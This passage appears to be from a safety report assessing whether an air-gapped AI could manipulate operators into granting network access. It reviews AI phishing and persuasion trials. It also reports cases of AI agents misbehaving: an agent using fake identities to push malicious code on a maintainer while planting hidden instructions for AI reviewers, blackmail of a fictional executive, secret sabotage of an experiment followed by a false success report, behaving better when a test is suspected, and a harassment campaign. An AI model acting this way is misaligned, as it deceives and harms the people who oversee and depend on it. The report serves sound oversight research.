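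Participants in these experiments mostly heard short clips of strangers. An operator who has worked beside someone for years might notice a wrong turn of phrase or an odd pause. But the operator would not be listening for a fake, and could blame small flaws on a poor phone line. It is hard to tell which effect would be larger. The Arup employee's experience suggests that knowing one's colleagues is not enough to detect a fake, although he may not have known the chief financial officer well.

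### Spear phishing by people and by models

Spear phishing requires research on each target, which used to limit how many people an attacker could pursue. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could do both the research and the writing. The researchers divided 101 volunteers into four groups and recorded who clicked a link in the email they received.

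| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular: a generic phishing email, as a control | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI, fully automated | 54% |
| AI, with a person correcting its work | 56% |

The AI system gathered public information about each volunteer, and the researchers judged the results accurate and useful in 88% of cases. Human correction barely changed the click rate. With about 25 people in each group, one person's choice shifts the click rate by about four points, so the experiment cannot show that AI and experts are exactly equally effective. The gap between both of them and the control is too large to be explained by a few people's choices. The control email was both generic and less carefully written, so the experiment does not show how much of that gap came from the personal details.

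*Devising and Detecting Phishing*, published a year earlier by Heiding and other colleagues, found that models were much worse than skilled people at writing phishing emails. Emails written by GPT-4 drew clicks from 30% to 44% of recipients, while emails people wrote using a set of expert rules drew 69% to 79%. That experiment had 112 participants and used different emails, so its percentages are not directly comparable with those from the later one. Still, models matched skilled people in the later experiment after doing clearly worse in the earlier one.

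Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, reports a similar trend among its customers' employees. *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* states that simulated attacks by the company's AI were 31% less effective than those by its human experts in 2023, and 24% more effective by March 2025. Hoxhunt profits from concern about AI phishing, and it chose both the experts and the AI system. But the participants received the emails at work, so their situation was closer to an operator's than that of paid or student volunteers.

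AI-written phishing emails do not always get high click rates. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested them on 108 older volunteers, about 11% of whom clicked. The emails were not tailored to individual recipients. The study shows that chatbots will produce usable phishing emails, but it had no human-written emails for comparison, so it does not show that chatbots write better ones than people do.

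Isolation should affect research on the target more than any other part of spear phishing. Heiding's system could search the web for information about each volunteer, which a system behind an air gap cannot do.

### Clicking a link and granting access

Clicks are easy to count, but they are weak evidence of what an operator would do. Someone who doubts the sender can still click a link out of curiosity and close the page a second later, and researchers record that as a success. Some security software also opens links automatically to inspect them, which can inflate the count unless researchers filter out those visits.

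Granting network access takes more than clicking a link. The help-desk worker at the Co-op had to accept the caller's identity and then change an account, and the Arup employee had to make 15 separate payments. An operator who connected an isolated system to a network would knowingly be breaking a rule, perhaps in several steps, and could stop or ask someone at each one. Even a person who often clicks links in emails might refuse at the first step.

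In Gressel's experiment, which comes closer, the model asked volunteers to install an app, but no rule prohibited them from doing so. The frauds at MGM, the Co-op and Arup are better evidence that a false identity can lead employees to take consequential actions at work. These cases do not provide a success rate, because companies seldom report the calls their staff turned away.

A click would help a system behind an air gap even less. On an ordinary computer, a click can open a malicious website or start a download, but on an isolated machine a link leads nowhere, so the system would need an operator to do something more deliberate. It would also have fewer chances. An attacker who emails thousands of strangers can profit if 1% of them respond, whereas an isolated system may have only a handful of operators to approach, and any who recognised an attempt could warn the others.

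## How far AI persuasion changes what people do

An operator could come to believe that an isolated system deserves a network connection and still refuse to connect it. Persuasion can change a person's opinion, change their answer in a paid task, or lead them to act against their duty, and accounts of persuasive AI often fail to distinguish these outcomes. Only the last would give the system network access. Researchers have measured opinions many times and quiz answers or small actions less often, but none of the main persuasion trials tested whether a model could talk someone into breaking a rule they were responsible for keeping.

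### Changing opinions

Most of the evidence concerns political opinions, which researchers can easily measure before and after a conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. On average across models and instructions, these conversations raised agreement by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with no persuasive conversation. Talking to GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a short message it had written.

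Personal information made surprisingly little difference. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included details such as age and party. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. This suggests that a system that found personal details in an operator's files would not gain much by tailoring its arguments to the operator, which is mildly reassuring. But the result has little bearing on the use of such details for impersonation, as in Steve's case.

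The number of factual claims mattered much more. Models that made more of them in a conversation persuaded more people, but the claims also tended to be less accurate. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the researchers estimated that 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

The most demanding comparison with human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI models did. The models beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and members of the public by 8.2. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after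 talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the type of persuader.

The debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written in their place. They improved by about a point, which could have been chance. The researchers closed the gap only by limiting the AI to messages of around 50 words, sent after about a minute and a half. Without that limit, it wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly. The models' advantage therefore seems to come largely from how much information they can produce rather than from a deeper understanding of people. Limiting a system to short, slow replies might remove much of that advantage, but the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion.

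These results may not apply in every setting. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier studies that disagreed about whether models or people persuade better, and attributes much of the variation to context. In the contest with the debaters, everyone communicated by text with a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have less of an advantage over someone the audience already knows and trusts. An operator knows and trusts their colleagues, so a colleague who argued against granting network access might do better than the debaters did.

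### Changing answers in a paid task

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* reports an experiment in which a wrong answer could cost participants money, unlike a change of opinion in a survey. The 888 quiz takers each answered ten two-choice questions and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Some worked alone. The others chatted with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for persuading them. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

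People working alone got 70% of the questions right. The table gives the accuracy of those who had a partner.

| Partner | When arguing for the right answer | When arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |
| Paid person | 78% | 62% |

Claude was better than the paid persuaders at both helping and misleading people. In *Import AI 414*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, Clark announced the result with the words "Superpersuasion is here", which seems too strong. Even when Claude argued for the wrong answer, people were right more often than not, and many of those who were wrong would have been wrong anyway. On roughly one question in seven, it led people to give a wrong answer when they would otherwise have been right. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders from the first experiment,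 although it was better at misleading people.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by about a point with each question, mostly because people became less willing to follow Claude towards wrong answers. After Claude had argued for a wrong answer when quiz takers were confident of the right one, they followed its advice 61% of the time, down from 73%. The same experience with a human partner made no clear difference.

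An operator who caught a system in one obvious falsehood might likewise become much harder to persuade. But Claude had to argue for the wrong answer about half the time, so quiz takers had many chances to notice it was unreliable. A system that had answered its operators accurately for months would give them no such warning before its first deceptive request.

### Small real actions

Persuading people that a cause is good and getting them to act on it appear to be different abilities. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which models asked participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required participants to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. A conversation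 of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral conversation.

The models and instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Instructions to provide information worked best for changing opinions but worst for getting people to sign. A high or low score on an opinion test may therefore be weak evidence of whether a model could get an operator to act.

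In the petition experiments, the models also changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, but most of the signatures they got came from people who already did. An operator who already sympathises with a system is therefore a greater concern than a sceptic it might persuade. Blake Lemoine, for example, was already convinced that LaMDA deserved help by the time he contacted a lawyer.

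Models can also get people to donate money. In the last of the experiments that compared AI with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised about 7p more per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised about 21p more.

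Google DeepMind has tested whether AI's influence on what people do carries over from one subject to another. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some read one-sided information cards, while others talked to a model with a hidden goal of steering them towards one option.

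Compared with the cards, talking to the model made people more likely to sign a petition about the policy and to stake a bonus on the investment. It had no clear effect on whether they would give up money for a trial of the supplement or consult a health adviser about it. The investments, supplements and campaign groups were fictitious, but participants did not know this when they decided. Success in finance did not predict success in health, so none of these subjects is a reliable guide to how staff would respond to a request for network access.

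The same studies compared models told to manipulate people with models given only the hidden goal and told not to deceive. Manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, appeared in 30% of responses from the first group and 9% from the second. Yet the models told to manipulate were usually no more successful, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour. A monitor that counted manipulative phrases could therefore miss a system that influenced its operators without using them.

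Google DeepMind had earlier tested whether a chatbot could get participants to follow a link or run code. Running unfamiliar code can compromise a computer, so it is closer to granting network access than signing a petition is. But study participants can reasonably assume that the researchers would not let the code do damage, and no employer has forbidden them to run it. An operator who ran the same code on an isolated system would have to disregard both the danger and their employer's rule against it.

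### How developers and regulators treat the risk

Developers disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the most severe risks of AI. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the abilities that would require extra precautions before release. In the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably result in severe harm. Google calls this threshold exploratory because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage.

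For models that reach the threshold, Google recommends a lower level of security than for models that could fully automate AI research. It reasons that harm from manipulation would develop more slowly than some other harms and that society could defend itself, so measures that greatly slowed innovation would not be justified. King (2026) adds in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in Google's controlled studies does not necessarily predict real-world behaviour. Google plans to study how voice, video and the ability to act as an agent affect manipulation.

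OpenAI took a different approach in April 2025, when it decided to handle persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework, the company's equivalent document. It relies instead on its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves its closest tracking for risks of harm that is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm counts as severe only if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

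Influence over public opinion fits some of these criteria poorly because it usually builds gradually, opponents can reply to it, and propaganda existed long before AI. But including manipulation gives Google a reason to keep measuring the ability before it becomes dangerous. Restrictions on customers also don't stop a model from manipulating people when no customer has asked it to.

The EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. According to Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI that accompanies the Act also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Focusing on outcomes has the advantage of leaving room for ordinary advertising and advocacy. But before releasing a model, a developer can observe its behavior more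 reliably than it can predict the eventual harm, so the researchers also measure manipulative attempts.

Much of this debate concerns manipulating large numbers of people, whereas the isolation scenario requires manipulating only one. Google's reasons for a lower level of security do not apply well to that scenario, because an operator can connect a system in minutes and public debate cannot correct the mistake before the system uses the connection. Google classes harmful manipulation as misuse, meaning harm by people who exploit a model. It has separate provisions for misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. Those provisions cover the ability to get around oversight, which could include persuading an overseer.

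OpenAI's framework covers the scenario more directly under "long-range autonomy", a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, including social engineering where necessary. OpenAI moved mass persuasion out of the framework but kept the kind of persuasion that an isolated system would need. However, long-range autonomy is only a research category, so OpenAI is studying it but does not yet treat it as a risk to measure at each major release.

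### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

AI models could plausibly become much more persuasive. They already outperform champion debaters using only text, and developers have released more capable models since those experiments. Targeted training may help more than size does. In the 2025 study, two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but trained differently by OpenAI, differed in persuasive effect by 3.5 points. That is more than the 3.2 points the researchers predicted from using a hundred times as much computing power. They also trained a small, freely available model for persuasion, which raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly that of an older version of GPT-4o.

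Hackenburg and colleagues also gave reasons to expect a limit on AI persuasion. Computing power may not keep growing at the same rate, and some theories of communication set hard limits on how far anyone can persuade people. The researchers thought the main obstacle was that few people would voluntarily sit through a long political discussion with an AI. That obstacle would protect the public much better than it would protect operators, who have to read a system's messages as part of their job.

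Operators already know that they are talking to an AI, but two findings suggest that this knowledge alone would give them little protection. The organisers of the quiz told participants that their partner might be an AI and that its advice might not help, yet Claude still misled many of them. The 2026 comparison with experts cites research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Seeing the system argue for something they knew to be false would probably protect operators more, as it did the quiz participants.

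The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's initial effect on opinions remained after a month. When researchers recontacted participants from the later experiments after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months. This fading matters for anyone hoping to change a society's opinions, but much less for an isolated system, which needs an operator to agree only once. A waiting period would help if the operator's conviction wore off in time, but the results for political opinions suggest that one day might be too short.

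The trials also measured the effect of one conversation or a few short ones, whereas an operator might talk to a system every day. Repeated conversations could strengthen the effect or, like the quiz, teach the operator to resist. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as an open question.

The best reason to doubt that the trials predict what an operator would do is that their stakes were low. Participants risked at most a small bonus or some unwanted email, while an operator who connected a system could lose their job and cause a disaster. Persuasion may also weaken as an action takes more work. In the first petition experiment, participants could raise money for the cause by clicking on a screen up to 100 times, and those who had talked to a model clicked only 2.3 times more on average. That small effect depended partly on one petition. But clicking is merely tedious, whereas connecting the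 system would break a rule, so this is only weak evidence that an operator's sense of duty would hold.

Some breaches of duty don't require strong persuasion, as happened with the robot carrying pizza in Ghent. People in the persuasion trials knew what they were agreeing to, because they could see that they were being asked to sign a petition. If an operator, like Steve, did not see where a request was leading, high stakes would not make them more careful, and a system much less persuasive than the ones in these trials might succeed.

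## What AI agents have done to human gatekeepers

In the persuasion trials, researchers told the models whom to persuade and of what. AI agents have also deceived or threatened people without being told to, in order to finish some other task. The clearest case AISI had seen outside a simulation came in July 2026, when an agent it was testing tried to get a software maintainer to accept malicious code.

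### The July 2026 tests

AISI was testing how well seven AI models could hack into two simulated networks. In each run, an agent had to find a protected piece of data. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. It stopped the tests within an hour and then reviewed all 122 runs. In 10 of them, AISI found a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

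Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35.

The conditions of the test made this behaviour more likely. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous hacking. It had not told the agents to avoid social engineering, because it was unclear whether models trained to behave well needed that instruction. Some of its instructions also mistakenly prohibited the intended route to the data. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route in 7 of the 10 runs with these instructions. In those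 runs it disregarded an explicit limit, but the limit left it almost no permitted way to succeed.

No agent broke out of its sandbox, the environment that separated it from AISI's other systems. The agents were already online, so they did not need to persuade anyone at AISI to connect them.

Some observers thought the result was predictable. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, called it "entirely unsurprising" that models with an open network and no filters had attacked real targets. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries more about people who deliberately equip capable agents to cause harm.

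Mitchell's explanation accounts for the hacking better than for the choice of victims. Human hackers often use social engineering, so a model trained on their methods would know about it. But the task concerned a simulated network, and the agent targeted people who had nothing to do with it.

### Pressure on a maintainer

In the most serious run, the agent first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then noticed that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, a website where developers share code. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's account, the agent looked for a project that this machine might download software from and chose one whose developers had no connection to the test. The agent expected that if the project accepted malicious code, the machine would download it. Security engineers call this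 a supply-chain attack because it reaches a target through software the target depends on.

The agent submitted its code, looked up the project's maintainers and wrote to them under invented names. A suspicious outside developer ran some of the code in an isolated environment, then warned publicly that it was malware. The agent denied this and used another invented identity to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the code. XenoSpectrum reports that when a reviewer pointed out problems, the agent called them an honest mistake, appeared to correct them and tried to add the malicious code again. The maintainer refused to accept it. The agent was still applying pressure when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. A timeline from AISI's technical report, which Willison reproduces, covers about a day and a half.

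The maintainer saw what looked like several people agreeing with one another, as in the XZ Utils case. But the XZ Utils attackers spent years building trust first, whereas this agent asked a stranger to accept its code almost immediately. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about how a maintainer would respond to an agent that had been helpful for months.

The agent came closest to success with the outside developer. While the developer was testing the code, the agent briefly had access to the environment where the code was running. The developer had isolated that environment as a precaution, so the access was of little use. The developer had no formal role in approving the change, and it is unclear whether the maintainer would have recognised the malware without the warning.

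The agent also planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants and left a false message telling the next AI agent that the maintainers had approved the change. XenoSpectrum reports that in five of the eight other runs Anthropic examined, the model expected an AI to review its code and tried to steer the review. An AI assistant that screens an organisation's requests before a person sees them is therefore another gatekeeper that a system could try to manipulate.

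One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with accounts and materials they could reuse. Later agents found and used them. If a manipulative system can leave notes for its successors, an operator may not stop the attempt by ending the conversation.

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had not seen this kind of social engineering of real people in any earlier incident or internal test. Anthropic considered the agent's breach of its limits somewhat less serious than one in a previous test, when Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library, because this time the agent had tried permitted methods first. Semafor notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic models hacked outside organisations earlier in the year, they made no obvious attempt to con people.

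Anthropic built the model and AISI designed the test, so each had a reason to prefer some explanations over others. They worked together but published separate analyses. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for an independent review. AISI paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened its controls, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

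### Whether the agent knew its target was real

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. This could have been an honest mistake, since the network it was attacking really was simulated. To find out whether it was, Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI replayed the incident with different information.

An agent on a long task periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and replaced misleading terms such as "persona" with neutral ones. They also added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. In some replays, they let the model continue while another AI system imitated the internet. In others, they asked it about the maintainer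 instead.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet it continued the attack in all 25 replays that contained all 16 additions. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so the model may not have completed a harmful action every time.

They then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. This worked much better than the facts had, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. The instruction might have worked better still if it had come directly from a developer or user, as it normally would, instead of appearing in the model's own notes. Even so, a system that disobeys a clear prohibition this often should not be left unsupervised with a network connection.

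If an operator asks a system whether an action would be wrong, these replays suggest that a correct answer is poor evidence of how the system will act. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But the result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models, all from Anthropic: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

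Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human developers keep such files. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason in the models' answers, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Honest confusion would probably have produced some errors in the other direction.

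Järviniemi and colleagues call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and think the most likely motive was completing the task. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish, whether or not the evidence supported those conclusions. They lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to confirm this.

According to Bot Mutiny, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's own replays from early in the run, but in 13% when Anthropic inserted a remark about possible harm to real people into the model's earlier reasoning. Similar considerations had little effect once the attack was under way. In replays from the middle or end of the attack, the model stopped on its own 2% of the time, and 5% of the time when the transcript made clear that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that the model had built up a kind of "momentum".

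This could explain why the warning worked in Anthropic's early replays while AISI's 16 statements did not. AISI's replays began when the model already had a plan and was about to carry it out. But the type of edit could also explain the difference, because Anthropic changed the model's reasoning and AISI changed the facts in the model's notes. If timing is the main reason, developers would do better to set limits at the start of a task than to correct an agent later. An operator who realised partway through a conversation that a system was manipulating them should not expect to persuade it to stop.

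Motivated reasoning could also make manipulation harder for a monitor to detect. Anthropic said that the safeguards on its public model Fable 5 would have flagged the attack immediately if they had been running. But Järviniemi and colleagues point to another incident, in which a different Anthropic monitor would probably have missed the problem because the model's reasoning made its actions seem acceptable. The Fable 5 safeguards are also meant to catch hacking, so they might not flag a system that only asked a tired operator for a favour.

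### Eight models in a hundred scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether other models would behave the same way. Each model started with a summary of failed attempts and a clearly defined target. The researchers recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and what reasons it gave when it did not.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
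|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
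| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Why a model holds back matters as much as how often it does. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 ever delivered malicious code. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it thought the attack would not work, so a more capable model with the same attitude might go ahead. Opus 5.5 usually held back because the attack was wrong or outside its task, which is more reassuring.

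Delivering malicious code also differs from deceiving a person. Opus 4.8 created a false identity in 27% of its runs but tried to influence a human reviewer in only 6%. It ran out of space for its reasoning in about three-quarters of its runs, so both figures might have been higher in longer tests.

GPT-6 Astra's result is the hardest to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning correctly identified the responses it was getting as fabricated. It might have behaved better if it had believed that real people were involved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had reported in September that the model attacked more often than its predecessors. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that such results should still worry evaluators, because the attacks broke the model's instructions in any case and because models sometimes wrongly believe they are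 in a simulation, as Mythos 5 did in July.

Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that similar behaviour in models from several developers suggests it is not a quirk of one company's training. He said developers have strong commercial reasons to eliminate it but have not managed to.

### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while the newer Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an unreleased model did so between 0% and 13% of the time. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic had improved its training, and the company suggests this may have contributed.

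AISI is less sure, because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested. Their predecessor, Mythos 5, raised this possibility in only 2% of the simulated challenges. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test might not behave well elsewhere. Neither AISI's experiments nor Anthropic's can distinguish between the two explanations.

Evidence from later models suggests that recognising tests does affect behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure based on the internal workings of Anthropic's models. By this measure, awareness of a test appeared to have shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic did not report how the choices changed, so awareness could have made the model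 look better or worse.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured the change directly, but for cheating on a task rather than deceiving people. Adding one sentence about measuring agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative.

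These figures fit both explanations. Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor even without the extra sentence, which looks like a real improvement, though some of that difference could come from Fable 5.2 recognising the test without being told. Adding the sentence reduced its cheating much further.

This uncertainty is a problem for anyone who runs an isolated system. A machine with no network and a few people watching it looks much like a test, so a model might behave well there for months. That good behavior would be weak evidence of what the model would do if it came to believe that nobody was testing it.

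### GPT-4 and the hired worker

The best-known case of an AI system deceiving a person is described in OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report*. In a test by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to tell people from software. It asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and the worker asked, half in jest, whether it was a robot. The testers had asked the model to reason aloud, and it reasoned that it should not reveal what it was. It told the worker that it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

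A researcher carried out GPT-4's actions on the website and gave it some help, though people often tell this story as if the model had planned and carried out the deception alone. GPT-4 did come up with the lie, and nobody had told it to lie.

The worker did what the model asked, unlike the maintainer in July 2026. But solving a puzzle for a stranger is an ordinary small job, and the worker had no duty to keep anyone out. The excuse was plausible, and the worker had little reason to check it. An operator asked to connect an isolated machine would have far more reason to be suspicious.

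### Blackmail in simulated companies

*Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025, tested whether models would act against the organisations that used them. In the most famous experiment, a model managed email for a fictional company. It learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. The researchers recorded whether it threatened to expose the affair.

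Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Blackmail almost disappeared when the scenario included neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict between the model's goal and the company's. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to do such things reduced its rate to 37%.

These percentages do not estimate how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. The researchers acknowledged two limitations: they had designed the situation so that blackmail was one of very few ways for the model to avoid replacement, and they had put the compromising information where it was hard to miss. A model might have treated the affair as a clue that it was supposed to use.

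The models' statements partly support this criticism. In a version where Claude Opus 4 first considered whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 7% of those where it said it was a test. The scenario's artificiality therefore did not simply encourage blackmail. But a model's stated beliefs may not determine its actions, as the replays of the July incident showed.

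Summerfield and other researchers, several of them at AISI, made a broader criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on scheming AI to the work of researchers in the 1960s and 1970s who claimed to have taught apes language. They argued that researchers in both fields relied too much on striking anecdotes and weak controls, and were too quick to describe behaviour in terms of human motives. The blackmail study did include a control, so the criticism about weak controls applies to it less than the one about human motives.

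An AI system could blackmail its operator without winning their trust, which a deceptive system has to do. It would need a believable threat and something to threaten the operator with, which an isolated system could find if its files included staff emails. The experiment did not test whether such a threat would work, because the executive was fictional.

Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Their own 2026 experiments include a simulated research team in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had objected to an experiment. The project lead overruled the model and restricted where it could post. In one run, having failed to persuade her, the model secretly altered the experiment so that it would have no effect, then reported success.

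Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did. The researchers had searched for a scenario that would produce failures, partly by trying versions on Gemini, so these rates are not a fair comparison of the models. In the run they describe in detail, Gemini admitted what it had done after the project lead asked precise questions about whether the experiment had used the approved files. Such questions can evidently help, but the agent in the July incident kept lying when people challenged it.

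### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the popular charting tool matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent that called itself MJ Rathbun. The project had reserved the task for human contributors. The agent then published an article attacking Shambaugh personally. Lynch and colleagues describe this as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision. He did not reverse it.

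The agent's owner later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published their account. The owner said they had neither told the agent to write the article nor read it before it appeared. However, they had given the agent a written personality that encouraged it to stand its ground, and left it to work with very little supervision. If this account is true, the owner made such an attack more likely without ordering it. The account is hard to confirm, and the owner had an obvious reason to play down their part.

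The case therefore falls between misuse by a person and deception that an agent undertakes on its own. It also shows how little pressure an agent needs to apply to do a gatekeeper real harm. Shambaugh came under public attack while defending a routine decision about a minor change. A less confident volunteer might have accepted the code to avoid the trouble. An isolated system, at least, could not wage a public campaign against its gatekeeper until it was online.

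### Which conditions the cases meet

The table compares four of these cases with the five conditions for an AI system to gain network access by manipulating an operator.

| Case | System sought access | It could reach the right person | Person trusted it | Person acted | No one else had to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI test, July 2026 | Yes, to computers outside its task | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
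| GPT-4, 2023 | Yes, past a check on a website | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blackmail experiment, 2025 | No, it sought to avoid replacement | Yes, in simulation | Not needed for a threat | Not tested | Not tested |
| matplotlib, 2026 | No, it wanted its code accepted | Yes | No | No | Unclear |

The July incident is the best evidence for the first condition. An agent deceived people to try to gain access it was not supposed to have. It could find its targets and learn about them only because it was online. The other agent that pressed a real maintainer had the same advantage.

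Of the four, only GPT-4 got a real person to do what it asked. It also had the most human help and made the smallest request. The maintainers, the only two real gatekeepers with something to protect, both refused. That is encouraging, but both could inspect the code, and neither had worked with the agent long enough to trust it or become attached to it.

None of these cases shows an AI persuading an operator to connect an isolated system. This offers limited reassurance, because agents that are already online have no reason to try. Searches for misbehaviour could also miss failed attempts. After its own security incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as the four it already knew about. But the first stage of that scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and a model that tried and failed to persuade a member of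 staff to connect it might not have left any.

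## Safeguards that hold when one person has been persuaded

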